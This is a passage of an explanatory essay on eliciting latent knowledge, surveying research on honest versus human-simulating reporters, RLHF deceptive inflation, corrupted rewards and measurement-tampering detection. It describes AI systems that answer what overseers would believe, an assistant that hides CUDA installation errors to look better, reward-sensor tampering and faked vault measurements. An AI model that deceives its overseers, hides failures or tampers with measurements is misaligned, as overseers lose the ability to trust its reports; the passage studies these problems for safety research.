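They tested it on networks they had not used to choose the anchor weights. In one test, they trained an image classifier on one network's relative states and applied it to another's. The F1 score was 71.1 with 300 random anchors and 88.1 with 300 learned ones, close to the 90.3 of a classifier trained directly on the second network. In another test, they used the small language model TinyLlama's state for a sentence to search for the same sentence among GPT-2's states. The correct sentence ranked first 0.5% of the time with the older method and 93.4% with the new one.

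This takes far more than 300 shared observations. In the image test, performance levelled off only when the averages drew on about 5,000 to 10,000 paired items. Svendsen and colleagues also note that an anchor can't lie outside the range of those items, and that the method has no guarantee if the two spaces differ by a severe nonlinear distortion. In the three-feature vault, v = d + c holds for every average of the anchors, so learning would never place an anchor at undetectable tampering.

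Moschella (2024) makes a similar point about the older method in his doctoral thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*. He says the simple relation between two networks holds where their data lie, but can't be expected to hold for samples unlike those data. He adds that paired anchors are often scarce, and that researchers still mostly don't know how many to use or which to choose.

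### A map fitted on unrelated text

A stronger test is to fit the map on one kind of text and use it on another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, paired a source model with a target model, both of which turn text into vectors, and trained a classifier on the target's vectors. They then fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the source's vectors to the target's, using only Wikipedia text and film reviews, and ran the classifier on the mapped vectors. They tested three pairs of models on four tasks.

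| Task | Guessing | Map fitted on unrelated text | Target's own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 25% | 71.4–85.9% | 92.1–93.4% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 7% | 53.5–79.6% | 99.1–99.2% |
| TREC (types of question) | 17% | 57.6–65.6% | 95.4–96.6% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33% | 44.5–64.0% | 62.4–77.6% |

Every result is well above guessing, so the maps captured something general about how the models relate. Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that the maps keep most of the accuracy is fair for news topics, but less so for DBpedia, where one pair lost 46 percentage points. Adding 128 examples from the task itself raised accuracy on DBpedia to between 94.1% and 96.5%. The map improved most when it had anchors of the right kind, as the three-feature vault would lead us to expect.

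Gorbett and Jana also fed the mapped states of one chat model into another's output stage, the part that turns the final internal state into words. With the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and the output stage of Llama-3-8B, the combination answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, as many as Qwen alone. With layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models, it answered none correctly. They take this to suggest that the models share a format for their output, which need not mean that they reason alike.

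The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. An output stage normally reads only the last layer, so it might have failed on Llama's own middle layers too. Gorbett and Jana also report that the maps fitted the training pairs almost perfectly at every depth, with a residual of about 10⁻¹², but that figure probably describes how accurately the computer solved the fitting equations. A linear map from about 3,600 inputs can't ordinarily fit 1.55 million pairs exactly, so the zeros probably don't show a perfect fit failing on new questions.

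Even so, the experiment matters for an owner who wants to read a plan from a predictor's middle layers. A map that works well on the last layer may show the owner the machine's forecast, which in the vault is the video the thief has faked, but little of what the machine computed to produce it.

### Why labelled tasks miss the disputed states

In all these experiments, both networks receive the same word, photograph or review, or a translation of it. The tests therefore measure how well a map connects two networks given the same content. None of them covers a case like a hidden theft, where the evidence misleads one side but not the other.

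Scoring also requires labels that the researchers trust, which is sensible but excludes every state that nobody can label. Suppose an owner tests the three-feature reporter on 20,000 fresh situations, and v = d + c in all of them. The score is 100% whether b = 0 or b = 1. Adding more situations of this sort would make the score more precise but would not help determine b.

The targets also differ in what they have already learned. In Gorbett and Jana's work, the target's classifier had learned every test category from labelled examples, and the map only had to send each vector to the right place. A human overseer may have the category "diamond gone" but no examples that connect it to an undetectable theft.

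A flexible map could in theory behave wildly between its anchors, but these experiments suggest that simple maps often behave well there. An owner can reasonably be more confident that a fitted map will handle an ordinary night it hasn't seen before. The results don't help the owner choose between the direct translator and the human simulator, because both are simple in the three-feature vault. One is d and the other is v − c, and a linear map can compute either exactly.

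## What the impossibility theorems prove, and what they assume

Anchors alone don't determine whether training produces a reporter that translates the machine's knowledge, one that predicts what a human would conclude, or something in between. Developers want to know whether better feedback can produce the first kind, an honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding true answers favours honesty under certain conditions. They also prove that some mistakes in the feedback rule out an honest reporter, and that feedback without mistakes doesn't guarantee one. The proofs rest on assumptions that several real methods don't satisfy, which limits how far the results apply in practice.

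### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the utility, the score the agent is trained to maximise. Arrows into a square show what information the agent has when it makes that decision.

Their running example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report with three measurements, M₁ (temperature), M₂ (rainfall) and M₃ (wind speed), and gives an answer D. The report doesn't include sunshine, Y, but sunshine affects all three measurements. The diagram therefore has arrows from Y to M₁, M₂ and M₃, and the system may be able to guess Y from the measurements.

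The developers see the same report. They can compare an answer about temperature with M₁ and base the score U on the result. They have no reading of Y, so they can't do the same for sunshine, and the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

A *distributional shift* is a change in the environment that gives one or more variables new probabilities. For example, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C because the reports now come from a hotter country. Developers can train under some set of distributions S, usually much smaller than the set of all possible distributions.

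Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy, a way of answering, to every shift. It is *robustly capable* if each policy earns the highest possible expected score under its shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers score answers against a different weather station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. This agent is idealised because the rule takes the shift itself as input, as if someone had told the agent that the gauge had jammed. A reporter in the SmartVault would instead have to work out from its own inputs that a thief had tampered with the camera.

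A *training strategy* consists of a score that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data under S, and an algorithm that turns a starting agent and the data into a trained agent. It solves ELK if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers questions honestly, including questions about variables the developers cannot observe.

### When honest answers are true

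An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value, and *honest* if it gives the value most probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. The football referee who repeats a linesman's mistake is honest but not truthful, because he lacks information. Friedl and colleagues add a referee whose linesmen are always right but who believes that someone has bribed them. When he overrules a correct report, he is also honest but not truthful, this time because his model is wrong.

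Under this definition, the reporter only has to give its single best guess. If it assigns 51% probability to "the diamond is here" and 49% to "the diamond is gone", its honest answer is "here", even though the owner would want to know about the 49%. Friedl and colleagues consider asking for probabilities, but choose plain assertions partly because language models usually answer that way.

Suppose the agent's information determines Y, so that for every observation that can occur, one value of Y has probability 1. Then, by their Theorem 4.1, there is a level of capability above which the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

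The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that does almost as well as possible under every shift must have an almost correct causal model. Let δ be the largest gap between the best possible expected score and the agent's. The agent's probabilities are then wrong by at most Kδ, where K is a constant that depends on the environment. The correct probability of the true value is 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Kδ. Once Kδ is below 1/2, the true value is the agent's best guess. If K were 20, for example, any δ below 0.025 would be enough.

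The borrowed theorem holds for "almost all" environments that meet two conditions: no single policy is best under every shift, and the answer doesn't influence anything that affects the score. A vault could easily violate the second condition. If the owner sends a guard whenever the reporter answers "gone", and then scores the reporter on what the guard finds, the answer has changed the events that determine the score. According to Friedl and colleagues, other researchers have partly extended the theorem to such cases.

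Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent's information doesn't settle the question. Suppose the league pays the referee for each call that an infallible video review confirms after the match. He earns the most by always giving his best guess. The owner of the vault can't use this scheme because there is no such review to check the answers against.

### When the checker makes mistakes

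To study fallible checking, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, E, to the diagram. In their example, an agent learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. Y is whether the code is really correct, E is the engineer's verdict, and the agent scores 1 if its answer, D, matches E and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, in some training situation, its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent observes. Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes such a mistake. The agent is then an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human.

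Suppose the agent can recognise a style of code that always contains a fault, and the engineer approves 70% of such code. The agent's expected score is 0.7 for answering "correct" and 0.3 for answering "incorrect", so an agent that maximises its score must answer "correct". By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, a sufficiently capable agent has an accurate model of the code, so this answer isn't its best guess about the truth.

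If the engineer approved only 30% of this code, the honest answer would have the higher expected score. The engineer would still be wrong 30% of the time, but the agent could not learn the mistake in this sense unless it could tell which code the engineer would approve. The theorem is therefore less sweeping than it first appears. An agent also counts as an evaluation simulator if it answers dishonestly about one style of code and honestly about everything else, since the engineer's verdict matches the truth in all other cases.

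Theorem 5.1 applies only to agents that get the best possible score. In the earlier example with five replayed nights among 10,000 labels, a strong enough preference for simple reporters could still select the direct translator. This would not contradict the theorem, because the direct translator would lose five points and so would not be robustly capable by the developers' score. Developers who expect learnable mistakes may therefore have a reason not to aim for a perfect fit.

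### When the feedback is perfect

Now suppose the engineer judges every piece of training code correctly but would miss the faults in carefully sabotaged code, which the training set doesn't include. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator both score 10,000 out of 10,000 in training. On 100 sabotaged programs that the engineer would approve, the honest agent always answers "incorrect" and the simulator always answers "correct".

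Friedl and colleagues derive this case from Lemma 1, a more general result about goals. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two scores if both have the same best policies under every distribution in S. The scores *diverge substantially* if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best by one score does very badly by the other. Lemma 1 states that when both conditions hold, training that may output any agent robustly capable on S may output one that pursues the wrong score elsewhere.

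The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the wrong score under every distribution. Since the two scores have the same best policies on S, this agent is also optimal for the right score on S. Training may therefore output it, and by the definition of divergence it does very badly somewhere outside S.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. One score rewards the most probable truth and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on S but makes some elsewhere, the environment is ambiguous between the two scores. A strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S may therefore output the evaluation simulator. (The proof finds a question on which the scores disagree, but doesn't put a number on "very badly".)

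This resembles the earlier argument about maps that agree on every anchor, but adds that greater competence doesn't remove the problem. The simulator in the proof has a correct model of the world and acts optimally for its goal under every distribution, so an owner can't detect it by testing whether it understands vaults, thieves or cameras. It would pass because it understands them well, just as a very good engineer understands a system well enough to predict what a less careful colleague will overlook.

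The theorem proves only that the strategy *may* output a simulator, not how likely that is. A strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 could still satisfy that conclusion. Indifference is also a strong premise. An indifferent strategy may output any agent with the best score on S, including one that answers every question outside S with the first word in the dictionary. Nobody expects that from real training, so the theorem is worrying only to the extent that a simulator is a more natural product of training than the dictionary agent. Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to think that it is, but those reasons aren't part of the proof.

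### Which methods the assumptions leave out

Real training is usually not indifferent between functions. The network's architecture, its starting weights and penalties on complexity can all make it favour some over others. As the earlier calculation showed, a complexity penalty can select the direct translator. Fine-tuning a model that already tends to answer truthfully might also favour the honest agent.

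However, Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The theorem therefore applies even to a penalty that happens to favour honesty, until somebody can show that the penalty does so. This definition is sensible for an owner who wants a guarantee, because an unknown advantage can't support one.

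The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This follows from the proof only with the further assumption of indifference between agents with equal scores. An ordinary training run may violate that assumption by computing its score entirely from the agent's answers but still favouring one of two agents with equal scores because of where it started.

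The restriction to behaviour excludes methods that use the machine's internals. In the formal definition, the score depends on variables the developers can observe, which do not include the agent's beliefs. A developer who could see that a reporter relied on the predicted video might penalise that reliance even when the answer was right. Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, as future work.

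The assumption that human and machine share the same variables makes it unnecessary to match two different sets, as the maps of Moschella and colleagues do. But dropping this assumption would not help the developers, because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something absent from the agent's model.

Theorem 5.2 also requires an evaluator that makes mistakes somewhere outside training. For some code, developers can replace the engineer with a program that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. If that program works correctly, sabotage doesn't fool it, and the theorem doesn't apply to questions about the specification. Developers could also write sabotaged code themselves and add it to the training set. The theorem would still apply to kinds of sabotage they had not thought of.

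Economists know many schemes that make honesty profitable, but these don't easily solve the problems above. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object. Weather forecasters can receive scores that are highest on average when they state their real probabilities, provided the scorer can find out whether it rained. Friedl and colleagues note that an ELK solution must also produce honest answers when no reward follows, as is normal after training.

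### The installer that hides its errors

Theorem 5.2 doesn't measure how much the feedback leaves undetermined, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does so exactly for a related problem. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune chatbots, when people see only part of what the system did. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and training then maximises the learned reward. The problem differs from ELK in that the unknown is what the human values rather than what the machine knows.

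In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The human sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that a failed CUDA installation leaves nothing in the log. The log then looks the same as if the assistant had installed the drivers and stopped.

Suppose the drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose also that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

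| What happened after the drivers | True value | Value the human expects from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Assistant stops | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that shows its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the human also values it at 3.5. An assistant that hides them is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the human values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training with RLHF as if the human had full information will therefore favor the assistant that hides errors.

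Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which occurs when a system looks better to the human than a reference policy does and the human overestimates it by more on average. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

A more suspicious human could prevent this. If p is the probability the human gives to a hidden failure on seeing the short log, a hidden failure looks worth 1 − 6p to the human, while a visible one looks worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look better unless p is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

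But suspicion can cause *overjustification*, Lang and colleagues' term for accepting a worse result to reduce how much the human underestimates the system's performance. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time and the human is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best plan is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the human. Trying CUDA with visible errors is worth only −2.5, but it looks better, so RLHF chooses it. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that the feedback ranks highest but that isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a truly best policy that the feedback doesn't rank highest.

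So far the learning system has ignored the human's limited view. Suppose instead that it knows exactly what the human believes on seeing each log. Let G list the true value of every possible run, and let B be the matrix that averages these values according to the human's beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, the feedback fixes BG up to a constant. Another list of values fits all the comparisons exactly when it equals

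G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant, BG′ = 0, and G′ comes from assigning a reward to each step. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. It plays the same part as the expression v − d − c in the three-feature vault.

The installer has such an ambiguity, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant arranged to hide errors. If the human thinks these two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their values. Both true values are 10, but the comparisons would fit equally well if success were worth 20 with errors hidden and 0 with errors shown. Given those values, the assistant would again hide errors, even though it had a perfect model of the human's beliefs.

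Lang and colleagues also give an example in which the ambiguity disappears. An assistant installs Python and may then install the NumPy library. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. But the human can compare a run that fails immediately with a run that does nothing, which shows how much a failure lowers a run's value. Adding that amount to the value of a run that installs Python and then fails gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The comparisons also determine the average value of the two runs that produce the same log, so the value of the silent NumPy installation can be calculated.

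This result is encouraging for judging hidden states. The comparisons determine the value of something the human can't distinguish, because the run consists of steps that also occur in visible runs. The CUDA example lacks this connection, because its two kinds of success occur nowhere else.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulations in which the learning system knew the simulated human's beliefs. The system found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth, the installer with even odds, it still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that simulation. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. Real people's beliefs are much harder to write down than those of a simulated human with a handful of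 possible logs. However, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) replaces exact knowledge of those beliefs with a weaker coverage condition.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

An older result, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), also concerns errors in the feedback itself. The paper describes a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. It distinguishes the true reward of each state from the reward the robot observes, and lets the difference depend on the state.

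Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no robot can be sure of doing well. Their proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate, so the robot observes the same rewards in both. If its behaviour earns an average true reward of 0.9 in one world, it earns 0.1 in the other. Under their resulting "no free lunch" theorem, any robot's worst-case regret (the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half that of the worst possible robot. They don't find this surprising, since the assumptions leave no connection between observed and true reward.

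Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which even a robot that reasons about possible corruption can end up with nearly the worst possible regret, because it settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the average regret per step reaches 0.99.

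Choosing at random among the states that look good reduces the damage if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. In the SmartVault, this condition fails once few plans still stop the burglars. Choosing at random among the plans that look good may then usually result in a hidden theft.

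To learn the true rewards, the robot needs *decoupled* feedback, meaning that it can receive a judgement of one state while it is in another. For example, it can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if the following conditions hold:

- Judgements received in certain safe states are always correct when they are available, and at most q of the other states ever give wrong judgements.
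- The robot can receive a judgement of every state from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states.
- The robot can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.

A single judgement is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe. Otherwise the robot takes a majority vote. If at most two states give wrong judgements, a vote across five states is enough, because at least three must be right.

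These conditions are sufficient, but not always necessary. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and in each state the robot receives judgements of both. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires each state to be judged from more than 2q = 2 states. But the two judgements of each state agree, and since at most one can come from a corrupt state, they must be right. If they had disagreed, the robot would not have known which to believe.

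Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, because the robot learns about each state only while it is in that state. Careful human evaluation in the laboratory can meet them if the laboratory is safe. However, Everitt and colleagues designed the conditions for faults that depend on where the robot receives the judgement, like the short circuit in the shower. They write that human evaluation errors probably need a different analysis.

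Undetectable tampering doesn't fit the conditions well, because the error depends mainly on the state being judged. If the owner reviews last night's footage from the office, from home and from a laboratory abroad, the thief's false picture is the same in all three places, so each gives a wrong judgement and counts towards q. If five places receive the same false footage, the vote needs at least eleven places, six of which must have another source of evidence. Connecting another screen to the same camera adds one judgement but raises the number needed for a majority theorem by two.

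A jeweller who opens the case has evidence separate from the screens. If the jeweller is certain to be right, one visit is enough, and the owner can ignore the screens.

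## Adding better anchors: staged tampering, informed labellers and AI assistance

The owner could have someone they trust stage thefts that fool everyone watching and then label them correctly, rather than hope that a jeweller discovers a real one. In the three-feature vault, one such label was enough to determine the map. Christiano and colleagues ask whether labels of this kind would also be enough for a powerful predictor. They consider increasingly well-informed labellers, and each time they find a problem that the new labels don't solve.

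They treat the question as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a world in which that training could produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer, even though the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly. The builder can object that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training wouldn't go that way in it. But the breaker's world doesn't have to be likely, so a method that fails in the game can still work in most vaults.

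### An operator who fools the viewers

In the starting data set, a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so the human simulator gets every label right. To rule out the human simulator, the builder puts a trusted person in charge of the actuators and asks them to fool other people who watch the video. The trusted person also writes the labels, and because they know what they were trying to do, they can correctly label episodes that the viewers misjudge.

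Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. A viewer who studies the video and the actions thinks of three others, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If viewers always think of three flaws at random, they consider the right one only 3% of the time. In 1,000 staged thefts, a reporter that imitates such a viewer would be wrong about 970 times, while the direct translator would be right whenever the predictor had modelled the tampering correctly.

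But the viewer could have followed the trick if the operator had explained it. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that draws the best conclusions anyone could draw with existing human knowledge. This reporter checks the video and the actions for all 100 flaws, so it misses a staged theft only if the predictor failed to detect the trick. The direct translator gets those cases wrong too, so no label favours it over this reporter.

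The two reporters give different answers only when the vault's AI system finds an attack that no person could have thought of. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the attack exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the theft. The other reporter uses human knowledge perfectly, but that knowledge doesn't include the fact about transistors, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

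### Assistants that teach the labellers

The builder next tries to improve what people know. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that operators learn about the transistors, stage the attack themselves and label it correctly. A reporter limited to the old human knowledge would then get those labels wrong.

The assistants might mislead people. Several proposals, including debate and iterated amplification, try to prevent this by training assistants only on tasks that break into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues think these proposals may have many other problems. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants work and are honest, but believe a counterexample remains even then.

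Gradient descent, which trains the predictor by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it. People extend their knowledge through changes they understand, and for some kinds of knowledge this may take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system could need much more computation to train.

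Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor knows. A reporter that uses the best knowledge the assistants can explain within the limit would then still agree with every label, but it would miss an attack based on anything that takes too much computation to explain.

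This counterexample depends on the budget for explanations being limited. An owner who could spend a hundred times as much on them might anchor states that couldn't be anchored before. But a competitor who skipped the explanations could then build an equally capable vault for much less, which is why Christiano and colleagues insist on the limit.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than people do, people might use something like it to improve their own picture of the world. The builder's last proposal, *imitative generalization*, considers many possible changes to that picture. A network learns how a person, with AI assistants, would predict events after adopting each change. A search then picks the change that leads to the best predictions. This search takes about as much computation as training the predictor would have taken.

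If this worked, people would know roughly what the predictor knows and could stage and label attacks based on that knowledge. This would rule out the reporter limited to explainable science. But the search rewards only accurate predictions, and the most accurate model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could predict the video accurately and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

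Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They imagine aliens who simulate our universe giving us the program. Working out its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running program we might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday objects, and the correct match might be obvious once found. They want to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any model, but they can't yet do so. Until someone can, the owner still has to fit a map from an unfamiliar model to familiar words, which might again produce a human simulator.

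### What the counterexamples prove

| Source of the labels | Bad reporter they rule out | Bad reporter that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer of easy cases | One that misses obvious tampering | Human simulator |
| Operator who staged the trick | Simulator of an ordinary viewer | Best inference from existing human knowledge |
| Operator taught by AI assistants | Inference from the old human knowledge | Best inference from what assistants can explain within the budget |
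| Person who adopts the best-predicting model | Inference from explainable knowledge only | Human simulator again, if the new model has no "diamond" |

This keeps happening because better labels only give the evaluation simulator from the impossibility theorems a better evaluator to imitate. A dangerous gap remains whenever the predictor correctly represents a fact about a critical state that the whole labelling process, with its people, tools and time, would get wrong.

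The four cases show that each of these labelling methods could leave such a gap in the worst case, but they don't prove that every possible method would. Nobody has shown that a real predictor contains knowledge that would take too much effort to explain, or that the best model of a vault does not represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues conclude that richer data alone is not enough and that training also needs some built-in preference for the honest reporter. In 2021 they also wrote that it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

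Even where a bad reporter remains possible, training may not find it. As the labellers improve, the bad reporter has to do more work, going from imitating one viewer to checking 100 flaws to reproducing the conclusions of a whole research programme. Penalties on complexity or computing time might then favour an honest reporter, and the bad reporter would also be wrong about fewer states. Better anchors are therefore valuable even if they can't support a certificate.

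### Staying ahead of a limited attacker

A burglar probably doesn't know any new physics, and a vault system of a given size can discover only a limited number of tricks. If the labellers understand every trick the system could find, a reporter that predicts their conclusions makes no dangerous mistakes. Similarly, some people Christiano and colleagues spoke to hope to use only AI systems whose work people can break into understandable pieces, and to rely on those systems to help find a more lasting solution.

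The owner could use the attacker's skill to produce anchors. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, suggest training a model to tamper in a safer test environment. If the environment is a simulated vault, the program records where the diamond is, so the label is correct even when nobody understands the trick. The method covers only attacks that work in the simulation, which contains only the physics its builders put in. An unknown flaw in real transistors would be missing from it.

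Christiano and colleagues worry that any method that relies on people outsmarting an AI system may fail soon after the system overtakes them, with little warning. They don't want to depend on "a perpetual arms race against our own AI". The lack of warning is the more serious worry, because an owner who has fallen behind may notice nothing unusual. If the number of detected tampering attempts fell from 20 in January to two in June, the defence might have improved, or the system might have found tricks that nobody recognises.

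An attacker that sometimes fails partway would give the owner some warning. For example, if a system fakes one camera's feed but not another's, the two images won't match. Roger and colleagues' benchmark tests whether such traces can help expose successful tampering.

### Four data sets with staged tampering

Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. Each example in their data sets consists of a text, several yes/no measurements and a true answer. In the *trusted* set, all the measurements match the true answer. The *untrusted* set is broader and includes tampering, but the detection methods can't use its true answers. When every measurement is positive, an example is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad.

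| Data set | True answer | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond object still in a Python list? | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the list | Programs built from simple actions that never fool the checks |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Simply written stories |
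| Text properties | Does a passage meet a certain condition? | Three features that an editor should add if it does | Cases without edits designed to imitate those features |
| Function correctness | Is a short program correct? | Results of test cases | Programs of at most four lines |

The researchers staged the tampering themselves instead of training an AI system to do it. For the vault, they wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions by a "protector" and a "robber", and a program combined them. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check. The protector has already changed the other two checks to always indicate a diamond. The training data contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

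Tampering can be much simpler. In the function data set, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 but would get 1 + 2 wrong.

Roger and colleagues deliberately left tampering out of the trusted set. Labelling examples of tampering would require a further check, such as human judgement, and they wanted methods that work even when tampering can fool that check too. People might also find it too hard to fake every measurement while understanding the situation well enough to know the truth. The benchmark therefore gives methods less help than they would get from the operator in ELK's staged thefts.

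### How the detectors work

For each data set, the researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then looked for signs of the truth in its internal state, mostly with *probes*, small classifiers that read that state. They compared several methods:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering that makes all the measurements agree.
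- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, in case the fake ones look stranger than the real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the internal state that separates all-positive examples from the rest. If n is a vector of length 1 in that direction, it replaces each state z with z − ⟨z, n⟩n, then trains a probe on the trusted set.
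- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the whole model further, but leaves untrusted all-positive examples out of the training for the combined prediction that every measurement is positive.

The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond data, probing for evidence scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently, writing in one place that no method comes close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that four methods do.

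The owner would also need a cut-off score below which to reject a plan. Roger and colleagues chose one without using true labels, by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves and assuming the lower one was the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and 3.8% got through with probing for evidence and 3.5% with dirtiness probing.

If the ten hidden thefts in the earlier search resembled these fakes, a detector with a 3.8% miss rate would miss 0.4 of them on average. In a search through a hundred times as many plans, it would miss about 38. If the search also used the detector's verdict in its score, it would favour the plans the detector misses. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their detectors against a system that was trying to evade them.

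The other data sets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence did best but scored far below the probe trained on true answers, and some simple methods ranked the fakes above the real positives. On text properties, probing for evidence clearly beat the simple baselines. On function correctness, no method did much better than the simplest baselines. The language model also predicted individual test results poorly on this data set, scoring 0.77 on the same kind of scale, so it may not have contained much knowledge to find.

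Detectors on the diamond data did about as well on programs made from actions that the researchers had left out of training, which is encouraging for an owner who fears new attacks. But the same people wrote the new actions and the old ones. The researchers also replaced the programming keywords with arbitrary letters, and the scores barely changed. They take this as a hint that the models mostly found patterns unrelated to what they already knew about code, and such patterns might be missing from a real vault.

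### Why tampering may be easier to find than other hidden facts

Roger and colleagues suggest two structural differences between tampering and honest success. One is that failed tampering can leave evidence. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, the measurements are usually all negative, whereas failed tampering may make them disagree. Those disagreements provide labelled examples of tampering even if nobody can label the successful attempts.

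In the three-feature vault, a probe trained to separate visible tampering from the two trusted situations could still miss a hidden theft. It would detect the theft if it computed v − d, which is 1 when the video shows a diamond that isn't there. But it could separate the training examples just as perfectly by using c, the visible sign of tampering, which is 0 in a hidden theft.

Roger and colleagues produced a similar failure in a variant of the stories that added a note stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence stopped working. They explain that the probe may learn whether an overseer would find evidence instead of whether there was tampering, which is a form of the human simulator's mistake. When they trained the whole model from scratch to detect evidence, some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

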